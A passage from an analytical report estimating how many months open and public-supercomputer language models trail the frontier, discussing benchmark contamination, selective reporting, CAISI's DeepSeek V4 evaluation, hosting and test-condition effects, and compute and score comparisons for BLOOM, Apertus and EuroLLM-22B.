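The paper describes the amount of contamination as realistic because each question had 4 duplicates among 10,000 training examples, about the rate it estimated for MBPP exercises in Olmo's data. But 125 questions were duplicated, so one training example in twenty was a disguised MuSR question. A general training dataset is unlikely to contain that much material resembling a single test. For Olmo, more than half of the difference also came from the clean model getting worse during training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. Ten points is therefore probably a high estimate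 of the effect of accidental contamination.

Some evidence suggests that accidental contamination has little effect. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) looked for a jump in a small model's performance on benchmark questions after their publication and found none. It also searched 55 billion tokens of web text for 13-token sequences from the questions. Only 2% to 3% of the questions had a match, mostly in source pages such as WikiHow articles, not in answer keys.

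### Why rankings can survive when distances don't

If contamination raises every model's score equally, the score gap between two models stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests whether this happens by comparing models' results on the original questions from four benchmarks with their results on reworded versions. A model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded ones.

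Xiao and Cheng first tried this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. These models' advantage on the original wording was 18.7 percentage points larger than a clean model's. Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The rankings on the original and reworded questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method misses models trained on the reworded questions, but a separate comparison with newly written questions gave a correlation of 0.972.

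This is good evidence about rankings, but weaker evidence about distance from the frontier. The 47 models differ so widely in ability that a few points of contamination would hardly change their order, but the same few points could change a model's estimated lag by months. Suppose the best score on a test rises by 3 points a month. If contamination raises a follower's score by 9 points and leaves the frontier models' scores unchanged, the follower will appear three months closer to the frontier than it is.

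Contamination may also systematically favour followers when we measure the lag in months. We match a follower's score to that of an older frontier model, which may have been trained before the test was published. The follower's developer collected training data later, when more copies of the questions were online. Ranking models from the same period wouldn't reveal this bias.

### Training for a test and choosing tests

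A developer can also raise a model's score on a test by training it on many similar tasks, without using any of the test's questions. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market for training environments, in which models practise tasks such as coding and get automatic feedback. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and other companies, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If an environment resembles one of the tests in a popular index, the later buyers can keep up with the leading companies on that index.

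Lambert suspects that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than leading American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he says their models are also strong in use, and he calls it "incredibly naive" to think that this focus alone explains their results. Training models on useful tasks isn't improper, but it becomes a problem for measurement when the skill doesn't carry over to work outside the test.

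New questions of the same type will reveal memorisation of the old ones but not this kind of training, which can raise scores on new questions too. Those models improved even on the unseen half of MuSR, which had no duplicates in their training data. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with their ARC-AGI puzzles. They kept the questions private to resist overfitting, but they argue that reasoning models now do well wherever their training covers the subject, which leads to new forms of contamination.

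Selective reporting can make a model look better without changing it. A developer can run 30 tests and publish only the 12 most flattering results, all of them accurate. The remedy is to choose the tests before seeing any scores.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

According to DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were 78 and 50 days older. But CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found it similar to GPT-5, which was 260 days older. The table shows CAISI's scores in percent, and the last column is V4 Pro's score minus that of Opus 4.6.

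| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | V4 against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
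| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| **Overall rating** | **1260** | **999** | **800** | **−199** |

On the scale of the overall rating, V4 was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

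Most of the disagreement comes from the first three tests in the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include. On those three, V4 averaged 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56.3%. On the other six, V4 averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2%, which fits DeepSeek's account.

CAISI ran GPQA Diamond with V4 and got the same result as DeepSeek, and it doesn't suggest that DeepSeek's published scores were wrong. The table also doesn't prove that V4 had seen test questions in training. V4 did badly on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, which are not public, but it also did badly on CTF-Archive, which CAISI later described as a public benchmark. Selective reporting and training for familiar types of test could explain the pattern without any leaked questions.

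One objection is that CAISI, as part of the US government, could have chosen tests that make a Chinese model look weak. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and didn't select them by their results, but it gives no date or public record of that commitment, so outsiders have to trust it. The suite can also change. The assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later had no result for ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench. Still, CAISI included three mathematics tests on which DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6, so it seems unlikely that it chose the tests to embarrass DeepSeek.

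The weights are also open to dispute. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and the tests within each field equally. Of the nine tests in the table, one covers cybersecurity, one covers abstract puzzles and three cover mathematics, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles count three times as much as each mathematics test. In a simple average of the percentages, V4 is 14.4 points behind GPT-5.5 if tests are weighted equally and 20.0 points behind if fields are. Weighting fields equally is reasonable, because otherwise three nearly saturated mathematics tests would make up a third of the total, but it isn't obvious that abstract puzzles should make up a fifth.

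CAISI's figures also have technical weaknesses. V4's cybersecurity score is an estimate, and CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores aren't comparable with the official ones because CAISI averages the results differently. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that Opus 4.6 scores about 69% officially and 63% in CAISI's evaluation. Comparing CAISI's 46% for V4 with the official Opus 4.6 score would give a gap of 23 points instead of 17.

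Finally, V4 might have done better with other agent software or a larger token budget. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave every model the same software and budget to make the results comparable. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result, which helps to rule out a faulty installation. But GPQA only involves answering questions, so this check can't show whether the agent software suited V4.

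Eight months is a better summary of V4's lag on unfamiliar or long tasks, and two months is fair for questions in science and mathematics. The assessment of GLM-5.2 showed a similar difference. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Public and private tests

The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?* compared when closed and open models reached the same scores on 9 public and 8 private benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The trends over time were similar on both, so public tests are still useful for tracking progress, even if they make open models look closer to the frontier.

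Leaked questions are only one possible explanation. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so the private group also tests somewhat different skills. Some public scores are also less reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score for every open model that was first to cross a threshold comes from the model's own developer. These scores could make the public gap too small even if no model had seen the questions.

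### Biases against open models

Some private tests may make the gap look larger than it is, because closed developers have had more access to the questions. FrontierMath is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withholds.

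In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI states that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on this material. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Even without training on the problems, a company can use them to choose between training methods. If this raised OpenAI's scores, its models would have crossed each threshold too early, and open models would appear further behind than they are. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

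ARC-AGI questions can also leak through testing, because ARC Prize tests closed models by sending its questions to the developers' own services. It therefore calls this set "semi-private". The companies must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some of it could leak over time. Open models often run on other companies' machines, so their developers are less likely to see the questions. To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares models' scores on the public and semi-private questions, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. CAISI describes the semi-private set as uncontaminated, which is a stronger claim than ARC Prize makes.

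Nobody knows how large these two biases are. There is better evidence for a third, which arises because anyone can host an open model and some companies do it badly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different companies and found that every model's score varied between them. Some companies cut answers short or returned empty ones. Others allowed fewer tokens than the model needed, or rejected requests because there were too many. Amazon's service didn't receive the setting for how long gpt-oss-120b should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

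Epoch AI counted rejected requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally wouldn't do. But answers that are cut short can easily go unnoticed. Hosting errors affected newer models more than established ones, which is unfortunate because people most want to know how far behind a model is when it has just come out.

Hosting errors particularly affect private tests. A developer's own service is usually the most reliable place to run its model, but testers may not want to send it secret questions. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the people who run WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's tests use other hosts for Chinese open models for this reason. Errors by those hosts may cause part of the difference between results on public and private tests.

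That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it controlled, with the developer's settings, and V4 was still 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Test conditions

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and still get different scores. On tasks that take many steps, the score depends a lot on the agent software, which gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the results back to it. The table shows how much various testing choices have changed scores.

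| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Agent software | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Software that repeatedly checks and revises answers | Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 | From 31% to 54% |
| Interface used to send requests | A MiniMax model on tau-bench | 23 points |
| Prompt | GLM-5.2 on mathematics | 5–10% |
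| Prompt and randomness setting | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, within the noise |

Most of these effects are larger than the gaps that people try to measure. Epoch AI notes that the choice of agent software tends to matter most for weaker models. A developer can easily erase a gap of ten points by comparing its model's score with specially adapted software to a rival's score with standard software. Using the same software for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it may not show each model's best performance. Chollet and colleagues report that the revision software in the table also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The two scores for Gemini 3 Pro therefore aren't really for the same product.

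On a nearly saturated test, the wording of one instruction can change which model appears to be ahead. Z.ai's prompt for mathematics only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, second among the five models in CAISI's assessment. A score 5% to 10% lower would be between 88% and 93%, which would put it last if the other scores stayed the same.

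Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. Chollet and colleagues describe one ARC-AGI puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved with 138,000. A fair comparison has to include the setting, and usually the cost as well. CAISI ran V4 and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. Its formula is

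weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because agent software resends the earlier steps to the model at every new step. For example, a run with 300,000 output tokens, 400,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens uses 300,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens. That would fit the PortBench budget but not the SWE-Bench budget. A model that needs more steps than other models can therefore run out of budget on a task it would eventually have solved.

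Numerical precision matters mainly for open models. Hosts can store a model's parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves memory but can make the model slightly less accurate. CAISI used the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to its own customers. To check that this did not seriously reduce the model's accuracy, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

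Safety filters can distort a comparison in the other direction. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the public versions' additional filters. This is the right way to measure what the models can do. But on cybersecurity tasks, an ordinary customer may get less help from the closed models than CAISI did, so the practical gap to GLM-5.2 could be smaller than the measured one.

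The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because, as Epoch AI explains, it uses a model's best score, including when the scores come from different hosts. A faulty host then doesn't lower the model's result if another host ran it properly. However, this rule slightly favours models that Epoch AI has tested more often, since they have more chances of a lucky score.

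## The yardsticks applied to models trained on public supercomputers

Public research centres publish far more about their models than companies do, so the training compute of a model from a public supercomputer is easy to work out. Test scores are harder to compare with the frontier, because these models were often evaluated on different tests from the private models of their day, and several current indices and leaderboards omit them.

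### BLOOM

BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The model card by BigScience (2022) gives 11 July 2022 as the release date. According to the paper on the model, *BLOOM* (2022), it has 176.2 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens:

6 × (1.762 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware figures support this. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports about a million GPU-hours of computing on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so they ran at about a third of their peak, much like the chips that trained GPT-4.

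The largest known training run at the time was Google's PaLM, from April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. BLOOM's compute ratio was therefore 0.15, which puts it 14 months behind if frontier compute grows fivefold a year. Comparing BLOOM with actual earlier runs gives a minimum lag of seven months, because DeepMind's Gopher, published seven months before BLOOM, had already used more compute (5.0 × 10^23 FLOP).

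BLOOM's developers trained it on about 2 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. This was not a very efficient use of the compute, but nobody knew that when they planned the run. The more efficient Chinchilla, published while BLOOM was training, used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, BLOOM's compute could have trained a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The developers responded to Chinchilla by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which changed little.

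The best evidence on BLOOM's scores comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), which tested 30 models under the same conditions. Before that, models had been run on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. On HELM's English tests, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, so BLOOM, released in July 2022, was 25 months behind.

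That number assumes that BLOOM was no better than GPT-3. If BLOOM was slightly better, the first private model to match it came later. That model could have been the improved InstructGPT model that OpenAI released in March 2022, which HELM placed above BLOOM, and the lag would then be only four months. I would still rely on the longer figure, because BLOOM and GPT-3 are so similar in size, proportions and compute.

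BLOOM was about a year behind the frontier in programming. It solved 15.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, at the first attempt. The original GPT-3 had solved none, but in July 2021 OpenAI published its Codex models, which were trained specifically for code. One with 679 million parameters, 260 times smaller than BLOOM, solved 16.2%. The largest solved 28.8%, so BLOOM was at least 13 percentage points behind the frontier on this test.

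Other tests are less useful. On most of the SuperGLUE language tasks, BLOOM and comparable models scored close to chance, so those tasks were too hard to separate them. Rankings also depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt, with BLOOM generally behind OPT, Meta's open model of similar size, when there were none, but level or ahead when there was one. *GLM-130B* (2022) ran BLOOM on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, with its own prompts, but took GPT-3's score of 43.9% from the test's creators. The difference between those two scores is therefore partly due to the prompts.

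All of HELM's tests are in English, but BLOOM's developers built it for many languages. BLOOM wrote better summaries than OPT in a multilingual test, so 25 months may overstate its lag in languages such as French or Arabic.

### The compute behind Apertus

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus on 2 September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens, using the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the usual formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added up the operations in each part of the model, including those that compare tokens with one another, and got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 7% higher.

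Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the main run took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours. The chips have the same peak speed as an H100, so 6 million hours at full speed would give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Training performed just under a third of that. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that the 6 million hours exclude failures and downtime. They estimate that repeating the run, including such interruptions, would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which lowers utilisation to 21%.

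Apertus used 1/79 (0.013) of the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run when Apertus came out. That puts it 33 months behind at fivefold yearly growth. GPT-5 was more capable than Grok 4 but probably used much less compute. Apertus used about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, which corresponds to a lag of 18 months. Using the developers' own figure for Apertus's compute shortens both lags by less than a month. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both speculative, and choosing one model over the other changes the lag by 15 months, much more than the choice of formula for Apertus does.

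GPT-4, released 29.6 months before Apertus, had the first known training run at least as large as Apertus's. This gap is close to the 33 months from the growth formula and relies on a better-documented estimate.

### Where Apertus stands on tests

To measure a lag, a test must distinguish between models at the follower's level, even if frontier models have long since saturated it. The table compares the scores, in percent, of the version of Apertus trained to follow instructions with those OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

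| Test | Apertus 70B Instruct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 69.6 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 50.8 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 57.1 | 92.0 |

GPT-3.5 had already reached Apertus's level on the first three tests. If OpenAI tested the version behind the original ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, Apertus was at least 33 months behind on those tests. On GSM8K, GPT-4 reached Apertus's level but GPT-3.5 did not, so the lag is 29.6 months.

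Apertus answered MMLU questions with no examples in the prompt but could reason in writing first, while GPT-3.5 was given five examples and answered directly. The lag measured on MMLU also depends on which models count. PaLM scored 69.3% in April 2022, 0.3 points below Apertus. If PaLM had scored slightly higher, and if we counted models not yet available to the public, the lag would be 41 months.

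Apertus's 73.0% on HumanEval cannot be compared with GPT-4's 67.0%, because Apertus had ten attempts at each problem and needed only one success, while GPT-4 had one attempt. BLOOM's score on the same test rises from 15.5% with one attempt to 32.2% with ten.

GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, is too hard for Apertus. *Apertus 70B Instruct vs. GPT-4*, a page on the comparison site LLMBase, lists its score as 27.2%. Guessing would score 25%, or about four fewer correct answers on the 198 questions. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, a gap of 58.5 points. Guessing would have left a gap of 60.7 points, so the scores show that Apertus was far behind the frontier but not how far.

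LLMBase also lists a combined index on which Apertus scores 7.7 and GPT-4 scores 12.8. If those scores are right, private models reached Apertus's level at least 29.6 months before Apertus came out, which is in line with the older tests. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* lists the same 7.7 and ranks the model 223rd. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* lists GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at 60.2.

These index values are weak evidence. LLMBase gives no source for them, and two sites showing the same number have probably copied the same source. LLMBase lists no individual results for GPT-4, and the "reasoning score" it gives GPT-4, 12.8 against 13.5 for Apertus, is GPT-4's overall index value repeated. Apertus's index includes scores of zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of work on the command line, and on a test of reasoning about long documents. CloudPrice lists a host for Apertus that accepts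 only 8,000 tokens at a time, although the model can handle 65,536. If the testers used that host, a zero on long documents was inevitable.

Artificial Analysis has no score for Apertus on version 5.0 of its index, because no public service offered the model for testing. Apertus also has no known ECI. If it is no better than GPT-4, whose ECI is 126.0, then when Apertus was released, it was at least 24 points behind GPT-5.

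Apertus may be much closer to the frontier in some languages. Its training text covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Before instruction training, Apertus scored higher than every other model its developers tested on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in several languages. It also translated Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. But the developers didn't test GPT-5 or any other private model on these tasks, so the results don't show how Apertus compares with the frontier. On questions about Switzerland, Llama 3.3 scored 74.3% and Apertus scored 67.2%.

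### Equal compute, unequal models

Apertus and Kimi K2.5 are almost indistinguishable by training compute.

| | Apertus 70B | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Parameters active for each token | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 30.5 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Share of Grok 4's compute | 1/79 | 1/85 |
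| Months behind in compute | 33 | 33 |
| First private model to match it | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| Lag in months on tests | 30 to 33 or more | 5.7 |

Kimi K2.5 came out less than five months after Apertus, so better methods in the meantime explain little of the difference. The two models have few published tests in common, but DeepSeek-R1, which came out seven months before Apertus and took less compute, can stand in for Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 27.2% for Apertus, and 97.3% on MATH problems, against 30.8%.

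Both Chinese models use the more efficient mixture-of-experts design, while Apertus uses all its parameters for every token. Both were also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had not yet applied this to Apertus, and they give that omission as one reason for the model's weaker mathematics and coding. Both Chinese models also benefit from reasoning at length before answering, and Kimi K2.5 may have gained from distillation.

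Llama provides a cleaner comparison, because it removes the difference in design. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also uses all its parameters and also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its compute was nearly the same. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested both families with the same software. These are MMLU scores before instruction training:

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Gain |
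|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 61.6 | 65.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.4 | 75.9 | 12.5 |

The small Apertus nearly matched the small Llama, but the large Apertus was almost 11 points behind the large Llama. Apertus therefore gained unusually little from the larger run. Its developers also observe that the gap between their two models is smaller than in most families, but they don't give a cause. The large model used about nine times as much compute as the small one, which puts it 16 months closer to the frontier by the compute ratio, but it scored only 3.6 points higher on MMLU.

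Training data probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Apertus team used only openly available text, removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, and devoted much more of the text to languages other than English. None of these choices raises scores on a test in English. Instruction training widened the gap. Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that Meta released in December 2024, scored 87.5% on MMLU and 59.6% on the main set of GPQA, compared with 69.6% and 30.6% for Apertus.

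Apertus was about 30 months behind in both compute and test scores, but this doesn't show that the two measures agree in general. Efficiency was growing threefold a year and Apertus's methods were 2.5 years newer than GPT-4's, so its compute should have been worth about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in GPT-4's time. That is more than four times what GPT-4 used, yet Apertus scored lower.

The project's purpose matters when judging this result. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026).

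### EuroLLM-22B

EuroLLM-22B, a European model with 22 billion parameters, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. Its training took about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of Apertus's compute and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, EuroLLM-22B was 51 months behind in compute in September 2025, a year and a half further behind than Apertus.

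Its scores hardly reflect that. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested a preview version alongside Apertus and averaged the results by group.

| Group of tests | Apertus 70B Instruct | EuroLLM-22B preview |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 58.8 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 57.0 |
| Tests set aside during development | 51.4 | 50.2 |

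The preview was one to five points behind Apertus in every group but ahead on MATH, with 38.0% against 30.8%. The Apertus team ran these tests, so any bias in the choice of tests or prompts probably favours Apertus. On ARC-Challenge, EuroLLM-22B scored 86.4%, just above GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 was the first of OpenAI's two models to match it. On MMLU it scored 65.3%, below GPT-3.5. Its lag in September 2025 was therefore about 30 months or more, similar to Apertus's.

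### Apertus 1.5 and the date of an update

In July 2026 the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio and reason before it answers. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the team continued training the first version, using 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion more for the smaller one.

Sources disagree on whether this is a new model. Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, described the release as an update "rather than introducing an entirely new model". AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation of the model's training data summary, lists it as a "new model" published on 14 July, ten days before the official announcement. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that version 2.0 should follow in 2027.

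The choice affects the compute ratio:

- If all the training counts, the model saw 17 trillion tokens and took 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 1/70 of Grok 4's compute, or 32 months behind.
- If only the added training counts, it took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/595 of Grok 4's compute, or 48 months behind.

The first method is better because the new version depends on what the old one learned. The figure for Kimi K2.5 uses the same method, so it includes the tokens of the model K2.5 builds on.

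By the growth formula, Apertus 1.5 was a month closer to the frontier than its predecessor, even though it came out almost 11 months later, because Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026. In the lookup, the first known run at least as large as that of Apertus 1.5 was still GPT-4, which was by then 40 months old. The lookup is more informative here because the formula assumes that the largest runs had kept growing, which nobody had documented.

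Capability should be measured from the date of the version tested. If Apertus 1.5 were dated to September 2025, like its predecessor, a developer could improve a model for years and never appear to fall behind. Dated to July 2026, the new version has to match private models almost 11 months newer than those its predecessor matched to keep the same lag. It would need to match a model from about October 2023 on MMLU and one from early 2024 on GSM8K. The added reasoning could well make this possible in mathematics, but the team released the model without benchmark results, promising them for the following weeks in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

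### The results side by side

In the table below, P marks a published figure, C marks a figure calculated from published or estimated ones, and M means there is no usable figure. Months for EuroLLM-22B count back from September 2025, when the Apertus team published its test results. The BLOOM column uses PaLM as the largest known run, and the other columns use Grok 4.

| Yardstick | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM-22B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
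|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10^23 (C) | 6.7 × 10^24 (P), 6.3 × 10^24 by the formula (C) | 5.3 × 10^23 (C) | 7.1 × 10^24 (C) |
| Compute ratio | 0.15 (C) | 0.013 (C) | 0.001 (C) | 0.014 (C) |
| Months behind in compute at fivefold growth | 14 (C) | 33 (C) | 51 (C) | 32 (C) |
| Months since a known run was at least as large | At least 7 (C) | 30 (C) | At least 41, since PaLM (C) | 40 (C) |
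| Score gap to a frontier model | At least 13 points on HumanEval (C) | 58 points on GPQA Diamond, near the floor (C) | M | M |
| Combined index | About level with GPT-3 on HELM (P) | 7.7, against 12.8 for GPT-4, origin unclear (P) | M | M |
| Arena rating | M | M | M | M |
| Lag in months on tests | 25 in English, 12 in programming (C) | 30 in mathematics, 33 or more on other tests (C) | About 30 or more (C) | M |
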